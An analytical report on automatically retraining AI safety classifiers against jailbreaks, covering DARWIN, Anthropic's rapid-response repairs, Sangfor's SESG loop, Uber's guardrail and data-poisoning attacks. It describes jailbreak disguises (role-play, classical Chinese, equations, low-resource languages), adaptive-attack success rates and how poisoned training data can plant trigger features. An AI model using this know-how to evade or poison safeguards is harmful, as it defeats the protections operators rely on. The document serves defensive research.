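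The classifier starts as Qwen3Guard, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and goes through 20 rounds of training. In each round, the generator disguises harmful and harmless prompts, making up to 20 attempts per prompt and stopping once the classifier makes a mistake. Disguised harmful prompts that get through and harmless ones that get blocked become training examples. If every attempt fails, the system uses the last one. A separate model then discards any prompt whose meaning or correct label has changed.

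The labels come from the original prompts, so the classifier never trains on its own verdicts. Its training loss is

average ℓ(*G*(*x̃*), *y*) + *λ* × average ℓ(*G*(*x*), *y*),

where *x* is an original prompt, *x̃* its disguised version, *y* the correct label, *G* the classifier and ℓ the penalty for a wrong verdict. Qi and colleagues set *λ* to 1, which gives plain and disguised prompts equal weight. The plain prompts keep the classifier from getting worse at ordinary requests while it learns about disguises.

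Each round uses only 500 examples, 90% of them harmless. Over the whole training, the classifier sees 500 disguised harmful prompts and 4,500 disguised harmless ones.

On nine collections of harmful prompts, the finished classifier had an average recall of 95.0%, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for YuFeng-XGuard, the best of the other classifiers tested. A version trained on a fixed set of attacks from the final generator reached 89.6%, so nearly half of the gain over Qwen3Guard didn't depend on the attack generator and classifier improving together. Generating fresh attacks against the current classifier, but with a fixed pool of strategies, raised recall to up to 92.5%. The paper lists a single random seed for training, so differences of two or three points may be partly due to chance.

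Qi and colleagues also tested kinds of attack they had kept out of training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the classifier and 26% of the time against the final one. When the pool stayed at 50 strategies, the final success rate was still 49%. Training on simulated attacks can therefore help against unfamiliar ones, although about a quarter still succeeded, and these prompts were not adapted to the classifier.

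An attacker who adapts is much harder to stop. When the generator could make up to 60 attempts per request, it got 99.7% of the harmful requests in one collection past the original Qwen3Guard. Later versions of the trained classifier resisted earlier versions of the generator better, but new attacks still exposed weaknesses. The 95.0% average comes from fixed collections of prompts, so it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

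### Do simulated attacks resemble real ones?

DARWIN's tests used benchmarks, not production traffic. One benchmark, JailbreakHub, contains prompts that people had posted online, and recall on it rose from 80.4% for Qwen3Guard to 95.2% with DARWIN. This suggests that the training helps with attacks people write. But the generator also collected strategies from public sources, so the training may have already covered some of the techniques in JailbreakHub.

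The generator's selection rule could also make its attacks less realistic. A strategy enters the pool only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time against a model with 7 billion parameters. Some disguises work only on more capable models because a small model can't follow them, so they would probably fail this test. An operator protecting a much stronger model would want its classifier to learn these disguises. The classifier also judges one prompt at a time, so it isn't trained on attacks that develop over a conversation.

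The classifier that Piet and colleagues retrained every week, mostly on jailbreaks written by people, missed most of the prompts from two automated methods, which suggests that automated and human attacks differ. Their experiment doesn't show how well training on automated attacks prepares a classifier for human ones.

Anthropic has tested the expansion method on attacks by people, as described in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The company took about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to test it, and split them by date. It generated variants of the earlier prompts, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later prompts. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

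This is more realistic than testing on modified versions the researchers designed themselves, and dividing the data by date keeps later prompts out of the training data. But the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the retrained classifier. Some may also have kept using their methods from the earlier half. In production, attackers would notice that a method no longer worked and try another.

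An operator could measure the value of simulated attacks directly by training two versions of its classifier, one with simulated attacks and one without, and comparing them on the attacks it confirms in production over the following months. A fair comparison would need to include attacks reported by outsiders, because the operator's own monitoring may miss some kinds of attack entirely.

DARWIN and *Rapid Response* both start from requests already known to be harmful, so even better simulation would only produce new forms of those requests. It wouldn't show, for example, that a bank wants to block gambling advice. New kinds of content to block have to come from production traffic, a customer or a change in policy.

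### Learning the wrong lesson

A classifier trained on generated attacks can learn their style instead of their intent. If all the role-play in its training data is harmful and all the harmless examples are plain questions, it can score well by blocking role-play. Sangfor's production classifier had a similar problem and blocked most harmless role-play.

DARWIN's remedy is to disguise harmless prompts as well, and Qi and colleagues tested what happens without this step. PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests for testing whether a classifier blocks too much.

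| Training data | Harmless prompts passed, PIQA | Harmless prompts passed, JBB-Benign |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful and harmless prompts, both disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts included but not disguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both changes increased recall, so an operator that looked only at missed attacks would have chosen the worst classifier. The full version still blocked one in five of the harmless JBB-Benign prompts. The results show that harmless training examples reduce over-blocking, but are weaker evidence that the classifier has learned to ignore style, because none of the eight collections of harmless prompts in the evaluation was disguised. A direct test would measure how often the classifier blocks harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

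Blocking a whole topic is a similar mistake. If every harmful example is about biology and few harmless ones are, the subject becomes a good predictor of harm. In Anthropic's test of the expansion method, the false-block rate on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributes the rise to broader blocking of biology and expects generating more harmless, advanced biology examples to reduce it.

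Peng and colleagues spread the variants over many subjects, which makes it harder for the classifier to rely on topic, but it can still learn to flag anything written in the attack's style. If the variants differ in style but share one subject, it can learn to flag the subject instead. For an attack that hides chemistry questions in fiction, the harmless examples should therefore include ordinary chemistry questions, harmless fiction and harmless fiction about chemistry.

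Over-blocking is sometimes deliberate. Anthropic, for example, made Fable 5's original biology safeguards broad because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Adding harmless examples to the training data can correct a classifier's mistakes, but developers still have to decide how cautious the policy should be.

The generating model also handles some languages badly. It may write stilted sentences that no native speaker would use, which teaches the classifier to recognise bad translations. It may also lose the harmful meaning, much as it did with the encoded request about network access, so that the classifier learns from wrong labels. A checking model with the same weakness may approve the faulty variants, or it may reject most of them and leave the training set mostly in English. Neither *Rapid Response* nor *DARWIN* breaks its results down by language, so the size of the problem is unclear.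 An operator can check by asking native speakers to review a sample of the variants, and by testing the classifier on attacks that people wrote in that language.

### How fast can a developer repair its classifier?

Anthropic has published its repair procedure and some measurements. In its 2025 safeguards report, the company says it can often fix a vulnerability in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. It expects to need weeks or months to develop new defences against attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness. Its response depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how useful the resulting answers are, how much work a repair would take and how much the repair would disrupt legitimate users.

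The measured times for the automated part are much shorter. In the test on red-teaming data, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it. Releasing it could take several more days. Even if the whole repair takes only one day, creating and evaluating the classifier takes at most about a ninth of that time, so faster training would make little difference. An operator would save more time by confirming attacks and releasing updates faster.

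Recent repairs have taken longer than ten days. Access to Fable 5 returned 19 days after the US export controls of June 2026, though government decisions and outside testing probably took some of that time. The later biology repair took several weeks.

Measurements of the safeguards after a repair are also limited. There is a block rate for the one technique that Amazon's researchers reported. Anthropic (2026) also wrote that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong", but that is a judgement rather than an error rate.

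To help decide which jailbreaks are most urgent, Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. The rating depends on what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers can find it. Reviewers can raise the rating if no quick repair is possible. The draft doesn't set a repair deadline for any level. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

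How fast a repair must be depends partly on how quickly attackers find the next weakness. In a public challenge on earlier Anthropic classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, or about six working days for one person, which falls within Anthropic's stated repair time. But many people can search at once, and Anthropic cautions that its production classifiers are smaller and may be less robust than those in the challenge.

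In 2025, the company forecast that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions in a field would be available on no more than 10–20% of days. If each such jailbreak stayed usable for five days, the forecast would hold only if new ones appeared no more often than about once every 25 to 50 days.

Anthropic considers short periods of exposure tolerable because it expects someone developing a biological or chemical weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Blocking a jailbreak after five days would interrupt that help. The company acknowledges that its safeguards offer less protection if a small amount of advice is enough, since an attacker could get it in one afternoon.

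## How much of the loop has been closed in a live product?

Among the systems with published results, Sangfor's Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG) comes closest to a closed loop in a live product. Sangfor put the first version of its classifier into production on March 30, 2026, and SESG has been the main source of updates since April. Ming and colleagues, who are reporting on their own product, describe six SESG rounds in detail.

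The classifier is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Three programs, which Ming and colleagues call agents, do the automated work in each round. One writes training examples, another checks and selects them, and the third trains a new version of the classifier and decides whether it is good enough. The fourth round, which dealt with gambling, is an example of how the loop handles new content.

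### From a complaint to 4,000 examples

Once Sangfor's security staff have confirmed a threat from a customer's report or a cluster of unfamiliar conversations, they write a description of it and attach at least 30 examples from production traffic.

The gambling description lists four things to catch: coaching in betting strategy, practical help such as calculating stakes, help with cheating, and encouragement to gamble, for instance by presenting it as a way to earn a living. Under this description, a text is harmful if it advances gambling, whatever words it uses, so a regulator's analysis or a warning about addiction doesn't count. One of the published harmful examples is a question about which of two staking systems for Sic Bo, a dice game, is more scientific. Its harmless counterpart is a question about how banks can use data analysis to stop illegal flows of money.

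A group of language models then writes about 4,000 items in Chinese and English, some harmful and the rest harmless but near the boundary. If the threat is a new form, the models rewrite requests from a stock of more than 100,000 plainly worded ones that Sangfor's staff have labelled, and each keeps its original label. For requests in classical Chinese, the models shift the text into the old literary register, replace explicit terms with allusions, add a literary or academic frame to some items, and vary the wording with honorifics and particles. SESG limits the framing because too much of it can remove the harmful meaning.

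A judge model checks each item's label. Betting advice and a warning against betting share most of their words, so a judge asked only whether a text is harmful tends to flag both or clear both. SESG therefore turns the staff's description into two sets of instructions. For an item labelled harmful, the judge looks for reasons to exempt it, such as a purely theoretical discussion of probability, and for one labelled harmless, it looks for betting tips disguised as analysis. The same instructions apply if the batch is sent back for rewriting, so the boundary doesn't shift between attempts.

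### Choosing what to train on

SESG doesn't train on all the items that pass these checks. It first has the version in production judge each one eight times, with some randomness in its output. If *e* is the number of wrong verdicts and *p̄* is the average confidence, an item is

hard if *e* ≥ 1 or *p̄* ≤ 0.8,

and easy otherwise. The confidence condition catches items on which the classifier gets the right answer without having settled on it.

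SESG keeps every hard item. For each label, it then adds some easy ones:

easy items kept = *ρ* × hard items with the same label.

The rate *ρ* is 0.5 for the label the classifier handles better and 0.25 for the label it handles worse. If there are fewer easy items than the formula requires, SESG keeps them all.

A classifier that misses most gambling advice makes most of its mistakes on harmful items, so the hard examples are mainly harmful. Training on them alone would teach it to block almost anything about betting. Keeping more of the examples it already gets right adds harmless ones that teach it what to allow.

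Ming and colleagues tested this on the gambling batch. Their comparison of the settings gives only the total number of items for each, but those totals and the two rates imply about 1,520 hard harmful items and 560 hard harmless ones. The table's split between harmful and harmless items follows from those numbers.

| Items kept | Total | Harmful | Harmless | Recall | False-block rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
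| Whole batch | 4,000 | not given | not given | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard items only | 2,080 | 1,520 | 560 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| SESG's rates | 2,740 | 1,900 | 840 | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Rates reversed | 2,980 | 2,280 | 700 | 96.6% | 8.0% |

Reversing the rates was a fairly small change to the training data, but it raised the false-block rate from 1.50% to 8.02%, or from six to 32 of the 399 harmless test items. Part of this increase may be due to chance, because each setting has only one published result and retraining the same classifier with a different random seed can change its scores.

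The role-play round tested the opposite situation. Sangfor's first version blocked most harmless role-play, so the hard items were mostly harmless and the new version risked becoming too lenient. Training it on hard items alone had this effect, and recall fell from 97% to 89%. Recall was 97.7% with SESG's sampling rates and 95.3% with those rates reversed, while the false-block rate barely differed. The direction of the sampling therefore seems to matter in both rounds, though much less in this one.

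Selecting items doesn't clearly make the classifier more accurate than training on the whole batch. The selected items gave an F1 score of 98.6 on gambling, against 97.3 for the whole batch, but the two were level on role-play. The more reliable benefit is a smaller training set, since SESG keeps 50% to 70% of each batch and has to train on those items again in every later round.

### Retraining and routing

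Each round trains a new classifier from the same open model, Qwen3-1.7B, instead of continuing from the version in production. The training data includes the selected items from all earlier rounds so that the classifier still detects old threats. If a round goes wrong, Sangfor can discard it without affecting the weights of later versions.

The drawback is that the training set keeps growing. It started with about 200,000 records, and at roughly 2,400 new items per threat and seven threats a month, SESG would add another 200,000 in a year. Training now takes about six hours on eight H100 processors and would take about twice as long if it used all the records.

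After training, a fixed rule based on F1 decides what happens next:

- If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system writes a new batch of examples.
- If the score is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than five points, the version can go forward for release.
- In all other cases, the classifier gets a further stage of training.

The further stage uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The classifier answers each training item eight times, and a formula rewards correct verdicts. The formula penalises missed harm more than wrongful blocks, and gives more weight to items the classifier still gets wrong. If the new version fails the test again, the system goes back to writing examples. After two failures on the same threat, staff take over.

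The gambling version scored 98.6 on its own threat and lost at most a third of a point on the three earlier ones, so it needed no reinforcement learning. But its F1 on the moderation test set that Markov and colleagues published at OpenAI fell from 77.75 to 73.76. The routing rule compares scores only on the threats from earlier rounds, so even a large drop on this benchmark would not have triggered reinforcement learning. The next version recovered most of the loss, and the last one scored 76.8, close to the first version's 77.0.

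The reinforcement learning had a similar side effect in the role-play round. It lowered the score on requests disguised as mathematics, which the classifier did not learn about until the next round, from 73.2 to 68.7. Over the same step, the role-play score rose from 93.5 to 98.4, and scores on all four earlier threats improved. A test that covers only known threats can't detect this kind of loss.

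### Sixteen hours, two of them human

Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and preparing the description and examples. Writing the training items takes about five hours, checking and selecting them takes three, and training takes six, for a total of 16 hours. The two rounds that needed reinforcement learning took about eight hours longer.

Before SESG, staff labelled a new batch by hand, retrained the classifier, inspected its failures and repeated the process, usually several times. This took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Ming and colleagues write that SESG reaches an equal or higher score in roughly a fifth of the time. The ranges of hours for the two methods are consistent with anything from 18% to 60% of the time, depending on which threats are compared.

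The comparison plots elapsed time, so the manual figure of 40 to 90 hours includes time staff spent waiting for a training run. Comparing it with SESG's two human hours therefore doesn't show that SESG saves 95% of the labour. Labelling by hand surely took most of a working week or more for some threats, but the paper doesn't separately report the hours people worked.

The two hours also leave out several jobs that people still do. Staff do most of the searching for new forms of attack, and they built the stock of labelled requests that the rewriting depends on. Somebody also has to look at the clusters that turn out to be harmless, and new versions go through a release review. The published steps already add up to 16 hours, which leaves no time for the review.

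Sangfor faced 15 new threats from April to June 2026, and SESG closed 14 of them in about two months. Staff working by hand had closed at most three or four a month. Ming and colleagues argue that the pace now depends on how fast threats surface and pass the release review, rather than on engineering. That seems right, and it agrees with what Anthropic's figures suggest about where repair time goes.

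"Closed" means that a version met the score requirements and went into production. It doesn't measure how many such attacks got through afterwards. Ming and colleagues describe the 14 as closed autonomously, although a person had confirmed each one and written down what counted as harmful. They keep this human step partly because it makes the loop harder to manipulate. Chang and colleagues designed GuardrailAgent's memory to maintain itself with no human step, but they report experiments on test data, not months of use by customers.

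The one failure was an attack in a low-resource language, one with little text for models to learn from. The models that write SESG's training data are weak in such languages, so the batch was poor, and a second attempt also failed. Staff then took over the repair. The routing rule worked as intended and kept a bad update out of production. But the weakness affects any threat in such a language, and an attacker who knew of it could get around SESG by translating requests it would otherwise learn to block.

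### Scores on the six threats

Ming and colleagues selected six of the 15 threats for publication. Three are new forms of request: classical Chinese, role-play, and equations. The other three are new content: gambling, false claims about which country a territory belongs to, and dangerous safety advice, such as telling people to switch on an extractor fan during a gas leak. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column shows the best result among eight open classifiers with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, none trained on these threats.

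| Threat, in order of rounds | Just before its round | Just after | After all six rounds | AdaptiveGuard | Best open classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| Territorial claims | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 | 27.1 |
| Dangerous advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 | 88.8 |
| Gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 | 84.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 86.6 |
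| Equations | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 78.4 |

Each round fixed its target threat, and the fixes lasted. For example, the role-play score had fallen by half a point after one more round, and the classical Chinese score by the same amount after five more rounds. This is the best published evidence that a classifier can learn several threats in a row from generated data while still catching the earlier ones.

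The classifier learned much less about threats it had not yet trained on. After five rounds, two of them on other kinds of disguise, its score on requests written as equations had risen only from 58 to 69. SESG therefore does little about a threat until somebody has noticed it, so its value depends on how quickly that happens.

After that round, the false-block rate on role-play was under 2%, down from 67% in the first version, while recall hardly changed, from 97.4% to 97.7%. Nearly all of the benefit went to users who wanted harmless role-play. The generated data reduced false blocks, whereas much of the discussion about automatic updating concerns missed attacks.

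AdaptiveGuard, the system from Yang and colleagues, never started an update for the false territorial claims or the dangerous advice because its detector flagged neither, and its scores on both stayed low. For the other four threats, it learned from all the examples that SESG had generated. It came within three to five points of SESG on the three disguises and within 12 points on gambling.

This comparison favours SESG in one respect, because people had confirmed every threat for SESG, whereas Ming and colleagues let AdaptiveGuard's automatic detector decide whether it would learn at all. AdaptiveGuard would probably have learned much from the examples for the two kinds of misinformation if it had received them too. The near-equal results on disguised requests also suggest that most of the gain comes from well-made training data, which many classifiers could use, and from a person who recognised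 the threat.

The open classifiers were at a similar disadvantage, since nobody had trained them on these threats. Ming and colleagues also acknowledge that two of the model families work mainly with English and handle the mixture of Chinese and English poorly. Sangfor's last version trailed the best open classifier on five of six general benchmarks, by less than a tenth of a point on one and by ten points on another. That is respectable for a small model, but it isn't evidence that SESG produces a better classifier overall.

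### What the tests can tell

Sangfor took most of the test items from production traffic. According to the paper, the harmful items are ones the guardrail let through, the harmless items are ones it wrongly flagged, and staff added some where there were too few. A test built from a classifier's own failures makes that classifier look worse than it is on ordinary traffic and exaggerates any later improvement.

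But this description can't be quite accurate. If the first version had missed all the harmful items, its recall would be close to zero, yet it caught 43% of the gambling items and 97% of the role-play ones. Later versions may have missed some of these items, or the sets may contain attacks that staff discovered in other ways. The classical Chinese results show some sign of the expected bias. Three other base models, which Ming and colleagues trained on the same initial data, scored 88 to 90 on this set before any round, compared with 73 for Sangfor's own. If the set consists largely of mistakes that Sangfor's model made, other models would be expected to do better on it. But the other models did worse than Sangfor's on dangerous advice and gambling, so the bias doesn't explain the results as a whole.

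SESG also appears to have used the same test sets to decide whether a version was ready and to report its performance. This isn't stated in the paper, but the paper compares the published scores directly with the release threshold of 95, and those scores match every routing decision. The two rounds that went on to reinforcement learning had published scores of 92.7 and 93.5 beforehand, and the four that skipped it scored above 95. If the test sets are the same, no released version could have scored below 95 on the threat it targeted, because the system would have kept working on it or handed it to staff.

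The resulting inflation is probably modest. Most versions passed on the first attempt by a comfortable margin, so there was little opportunity to select one that passed by chance. But the researchers also used these sets to compare sampling rates, and each further decision using the same items makes the scores a little less independent.

Sangfor kept the 30 or more examples behind each description out of the test set. This prevents direct copying, but two messages from the same attacker can differ by a few words, and one can still be among the examples while the other is in the test set. Pal and colleagues guard against this at Uber by keeping near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from one attack campaign together when they split their data. Ming and colleagues mention no such precaution for the test sets.

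Three additional test sets come from published attack methods and offer a more independent check. Sangfor reproduced two of the attacks itself and took the examples of the third from its authors. The final classifier scored 94.0 on classical Chinese, 97.1 on role-play and 92.4 on logical notation. These sets contain only harmful items, so precision is always 100% and F1 is higher than recall:

recall = F1 / (200 − F1).

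The scores correspond to recall of about 89%, 94% and 86%, so one in seven of the requests in logical notation got through. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100. The smallest open classifier, with 0.6 billion parameters, did slightly better than Sangfor's on role-play. Still, scores on all three sets had been between 71 and 82 before the first round, so the results show that the classifier learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own traffic.

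The most serious gap is that Ming and colleagues give neither a miss rate nor a false-block rate for live traffic. They do show an alert in which the live classifier blocks a request in classical Chinese. The false-block rate of 1.5% on gambling comes from items chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the rate for ordinary customers is presumably much lower, but it can't be calculated from the published data. It is also unclear whether attackers abandoned classical Chinese after the update or found a variant that works. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, notes more generally that better detection after an update doesn't establish whether the training data was sound or how the new version will behave in use.

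SESG also handles only a single request, with or without its answer. Ming and colleagues explain that their customers' traffic consists overwhelmingly of such exchanges. A company running a general chatbot would also need to check whole conversations, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over many messages, none of which looks harmful by itself.

Ming and colleagues repeated all six rounds with the three other base models, which have 2 to 8 billion parameters. Every model ended with scores above 95 on all six threats, and most of the general benchmarks changed little. The training recipe therefore doesn't depend on one model. However, these runs started from threats that people had already found and confirmed, so they didn't test the search in production traffic again.

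Nobody outside Sangfor appears to have replicated the loop. The company has published the nine test sets, so others can compare classifiers on them, but rerunning the loop would require production traffic, a large stock of labelled requests and staff who can recognise a new threat.

### Which harms the loop learned

Sangfor's labelled requests cover ten categories of harm, which follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where the product runs. The categories include terrorism, pornography, self-harm, discrimination, subversion of state power (which covers the denial of fundamental state institutions), and disinformation that damages the country's international standing.

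False territorial claims belong to a category on national security. One published example is a question about whether hot pot restaurants in Chongqing must have switched to Korean chilli paste now that the city is part of South Korea. Llama Guard scored 0.9 on this test set, and the best open classifier scored 27. Llama Guard's developers probably never intended to block a question like this, so its low score mostly reflects a different policy, although Ming and colleagues count such results as blind spots.

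The threat with the largest improvement, from 25 to 99, is therefore also the one where a comparison with other classifiers is least informative about their quality. The improvement does show how quickly a loop can teach a classifier a rule it has never seen. The method works the same way whether the rule concerns gas leaks or statements about the state, and no step after the staff's confirmation checks whether something ought to be forbidden.

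### A second live product

Uber's Persona Guardrail is the other live system that has been described in detail. Its loop changes written rules rather than the model's weights, so it doesn't replicate Sangfor's results. The rules list what each assistant may and may not do, so the system also blocks harmless requests outside the assistant's job, such as a medical question to a ride-booking assistant.

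In Uber's system, signs of trouble in production lead to an investigation but never change the active rules by themselves. A separate program groups the confirmed errors and drafts new rules, but it can't alter labels, approve its own draft or edit the rules in use. The draft must pass tests on clear-cut cases, attacks and sampled production traffic, and an independent reviewer must approve every activation. People therefore make decisions at both the beginning and the end of the loop, and Uber presents this as essential to the design.

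Pal and colleagues measured the effect of one round of such edits on their own benchmark. After they sharpened the list of permitted requests, the system caught 93.5% of out-of-scope requests, up from 83.3%, while the false-block rate stayed below 4%. Errors on the same benchmark had guided the edits, though Pal and colleagues also report a check on held-out data. Adding a list of forbidden requests to the list of permitted ones caught somewhat more out-of-scope requests, but raised the false-block rate from 3.6% to 8.2%. A loop that adds a prohibition after every new attack could also increase false blocks.

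Unlike Sangfor, Uber reports production error rates, with a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% across various assistants. Uber labels production examples by having a stronger judge model assess each exchange without seeing the guardrail's verdict. People then decide the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

These live rates are better than those on Uber's own benchmark, where the guardrail wrongly blocked 3.6% of harmless messages and let through 4.7% of those it should have stopped. In an earlier comparison of models, the one Uber chose let through 15% of a general collection of attacks. Customers may send easier attacks than researchers write, or the rules may have improved since. The published account gives no sample sizes for the live rates. Even if reviewers found no misses, they would need about 150 confirmed cases that the guardrail should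 have stopped to be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 2%.

A false-block rate just under 1% would also be high for a general service. But Uber's assistants do a narrower job, and a customer whose question about a ride gets blocked can usually rephrase it or contact a person. Like SESG, the system classifies one message at a time, and Uber lists classifying whole conversations as future work.

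## Can attackers corrupt what the classifier learns?

Some people who send production traffic want the classifier to fail, unlike most people whose writing ends up in a training set, who don't know or care how the model turns out. When a classifier is retrained on live traffic, anyone who can send a request can also try to influence what the next version learns. Poisoning means deliberately supplying training data that teaches a system something wrong. While a jailbreak helps only the people who use it, successful poisoning changes the classifier for everyone until the operator finds the cause and retrains.

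An attacker may try to get certain harmful requests through by teaching the classifier to associate some feature of them with harmless traffic. An attacker may also try to make it block harmless requests, for example so that a rival company's assistant refuses its customers. If wrong blocks become common enough, the operator may loosen the classifier or switch it off, which would also let harmful requests through.

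Poisoning can also waste the time of the people who review suspected threats, even if no wrong label gets into the training data. Suppose staff can review 20 clusters of unusual requests a day and 20 arrive, one of them a real threat. If an attacker adds 80 meaningless clusters every day and staff pick 20 of the 100 at random, the chance that they review the real one falls to 20% a day. They would take five days on average to reach it.

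### Spam filters

Spammers have had the same opportunity for years, because many spam filters retrain on incoming mail. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker needs little access to exploit this. They studied SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. In their scenario, an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its staff receive, and an attacker sends them messages full of ordinary words. The organisation correctly labels these messages as spam, so the filter learns to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam.

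When attack messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker supplied much more than 1% of the text, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the data, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

In a narrower attack, the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The researchers added 300 attack messages to 5,000 ordinary ones and assumed that the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message. The attack changed the filter's classification of 12 of 20 targets.

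Nelson and colleagues also tried two defences. Before accepting a message for training, the first defence trained small filters with and without it and compared their mistakes on 50 other messages. It caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it could not tell the narrow attack from ordinary spam, because the damage affected a future message that wasn't in the test. The second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to the new scores. Legitimate mail no longer ended up in the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

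Removing unusual items from the training data can fail too. Koh and Steinhardt (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, got past a broad range of such filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. Other tasks are much harder to attack. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports that a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens withstood known attacks with 3% poisoned data, and with 10% when filtering was used. An operator therefore can't rely on a general figure for how much poisoned data is safe.

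Attackers have also tried to poison live services. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes spammers who reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" in Gmail. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but he gives no figures for the damage.

Such attacks can involve a very large number of accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of user votes at a large webmail provider and identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers may have hijacked to vote "not spam" on their own messages. The detection method had a false-positive rate of only 0.17%, but on a service with 100 million honest accounts it would wrongly flag 170,000 of them.

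### Poisoning a safety classifier

*Rapid Poison* (2026) tested poisoning on Peng and colleagues' method, in which a language model writes variants of a new jailbreak and a classifier trains on them. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier blocked up to 100% of harmless requests that had a feature the attacker chose, or missed up to 96% of jailbreaks with such a feature. The attacker could alter only the jailbreak examples, so clean harmless data and correct labels did not prevent the damage.

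An operator may not notice this kind of poisoning, because the classifier still works normally on most traffic. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that such attacks can preserve accuracy on clean data. If the attacker's chosen feature appears in one request in 10,000, a random test set of 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

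Corrupting one per cent of the training data is also realistic in a closed loop. A typical round of Sangfor's system, SESG, adds about 2,400 items to the training set, or 1.2% of the original 200,000. An attacker who corrupted the examples behind a single round could therefore affect a similar share of the data, although Sangfor's checks might catch the faulty items.

Neither Ming and colleagues at Sangfor nor Pal and colleagues at Uber report a poisoning attempt against their live systems. Their accounts don't show whether attackers rarely try to poison safety classifiers or the operators failed to notice.

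### How an error grows from round to round

A classifier that learns from its own verdicts can make an error worse even after the attacker has stopped. Suppose it wrongly blocks 100 harmless questions from crime novelists and is then trained on those verdicts. If each wrong label leads to 1.5 wrong blocks in the next round, the number of wrong blocks grows by half each round. If staff correct 40% of the wrong labels before training, each wrong block leads to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 new ones, so the number shrinks. The last row of the table adds an attacker who causes 20 more wrong blocks in every round.

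| Wrong blocks per week | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 | 759 |
| Staff correct 40% of wrong labels | 100 | 90 | 81 | 73 | 66 | 59 |
| Same correction, with an attacker | 100 | 110 | 119 | 127 | 134 | 141 |

If each error leads to *k* errors in the next round and the attacker adds *a*, the number of errors approaches

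*a* / (1 − *k*),

provided that *k* is below 1. In the last row, that is 20 / 0.1 = 200. If staff corrected two thirds of the wrong labels instead of 40%, *k* would be 0.5 and the number would settle at 40. When *k* is above 1, the errors keep growing until the classifier blocks nearly every question of this kind. The figures are invented, and in a real system *k* would change from round to round, but they show why an operator needs to correct errors faster than retraining multiplies them.

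This can also happen without an attacker. The malware detector in Kan and colleagues' tests got worse by learning from its own wrong verdicts. SESG is less exposed to this because its labels don't come from its classifier's verdicts. A mistake in the staff's description of a threat could still persist, because SESG stores the judging instructions it derives from each description and reuses them if the threat returns.

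### Feedback without an attacker

Blocking also changes later traffic in unintended ways. Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data the system receives next.

A classifier trained only on recent traffic may forget an attack it has learned to block, which would let the attack work again. Suppose attackers use a certain wording 1,000 times a week, but only ten times a week once the classifier blocks it. Four weeks later, a training set drawn from the latest four weeks would contain 40 examples of the wording instead of 4,000. SESG guards against forgetting by keeping the items it selected in earlier rounds.

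Harmless users may give up after a wrong block. If a service receives 10,000 harmless chemistry questions and ten harmful ones each week, about 0.1% of its chemistry traffic is harmful. If wrong blocks drive away the users who ask 90% of the harmless questions, and the attackers stay, the share rises to about 1%. A classifier retrained on this traffic may learn a stronger link between chemistry and harm, and its wrong blocks may then drive away still more harmless users.

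Other users rephrase a wrongly blocked question and try again. If 100 people each do this four times and the classifier blocks every attempt, including the first, the logs contain 500 blocked items. A self-labelling loop would treat them all as harmful. Counting one person's repeated attempts as a single case would reduce the effect, but only if the operator can link them.

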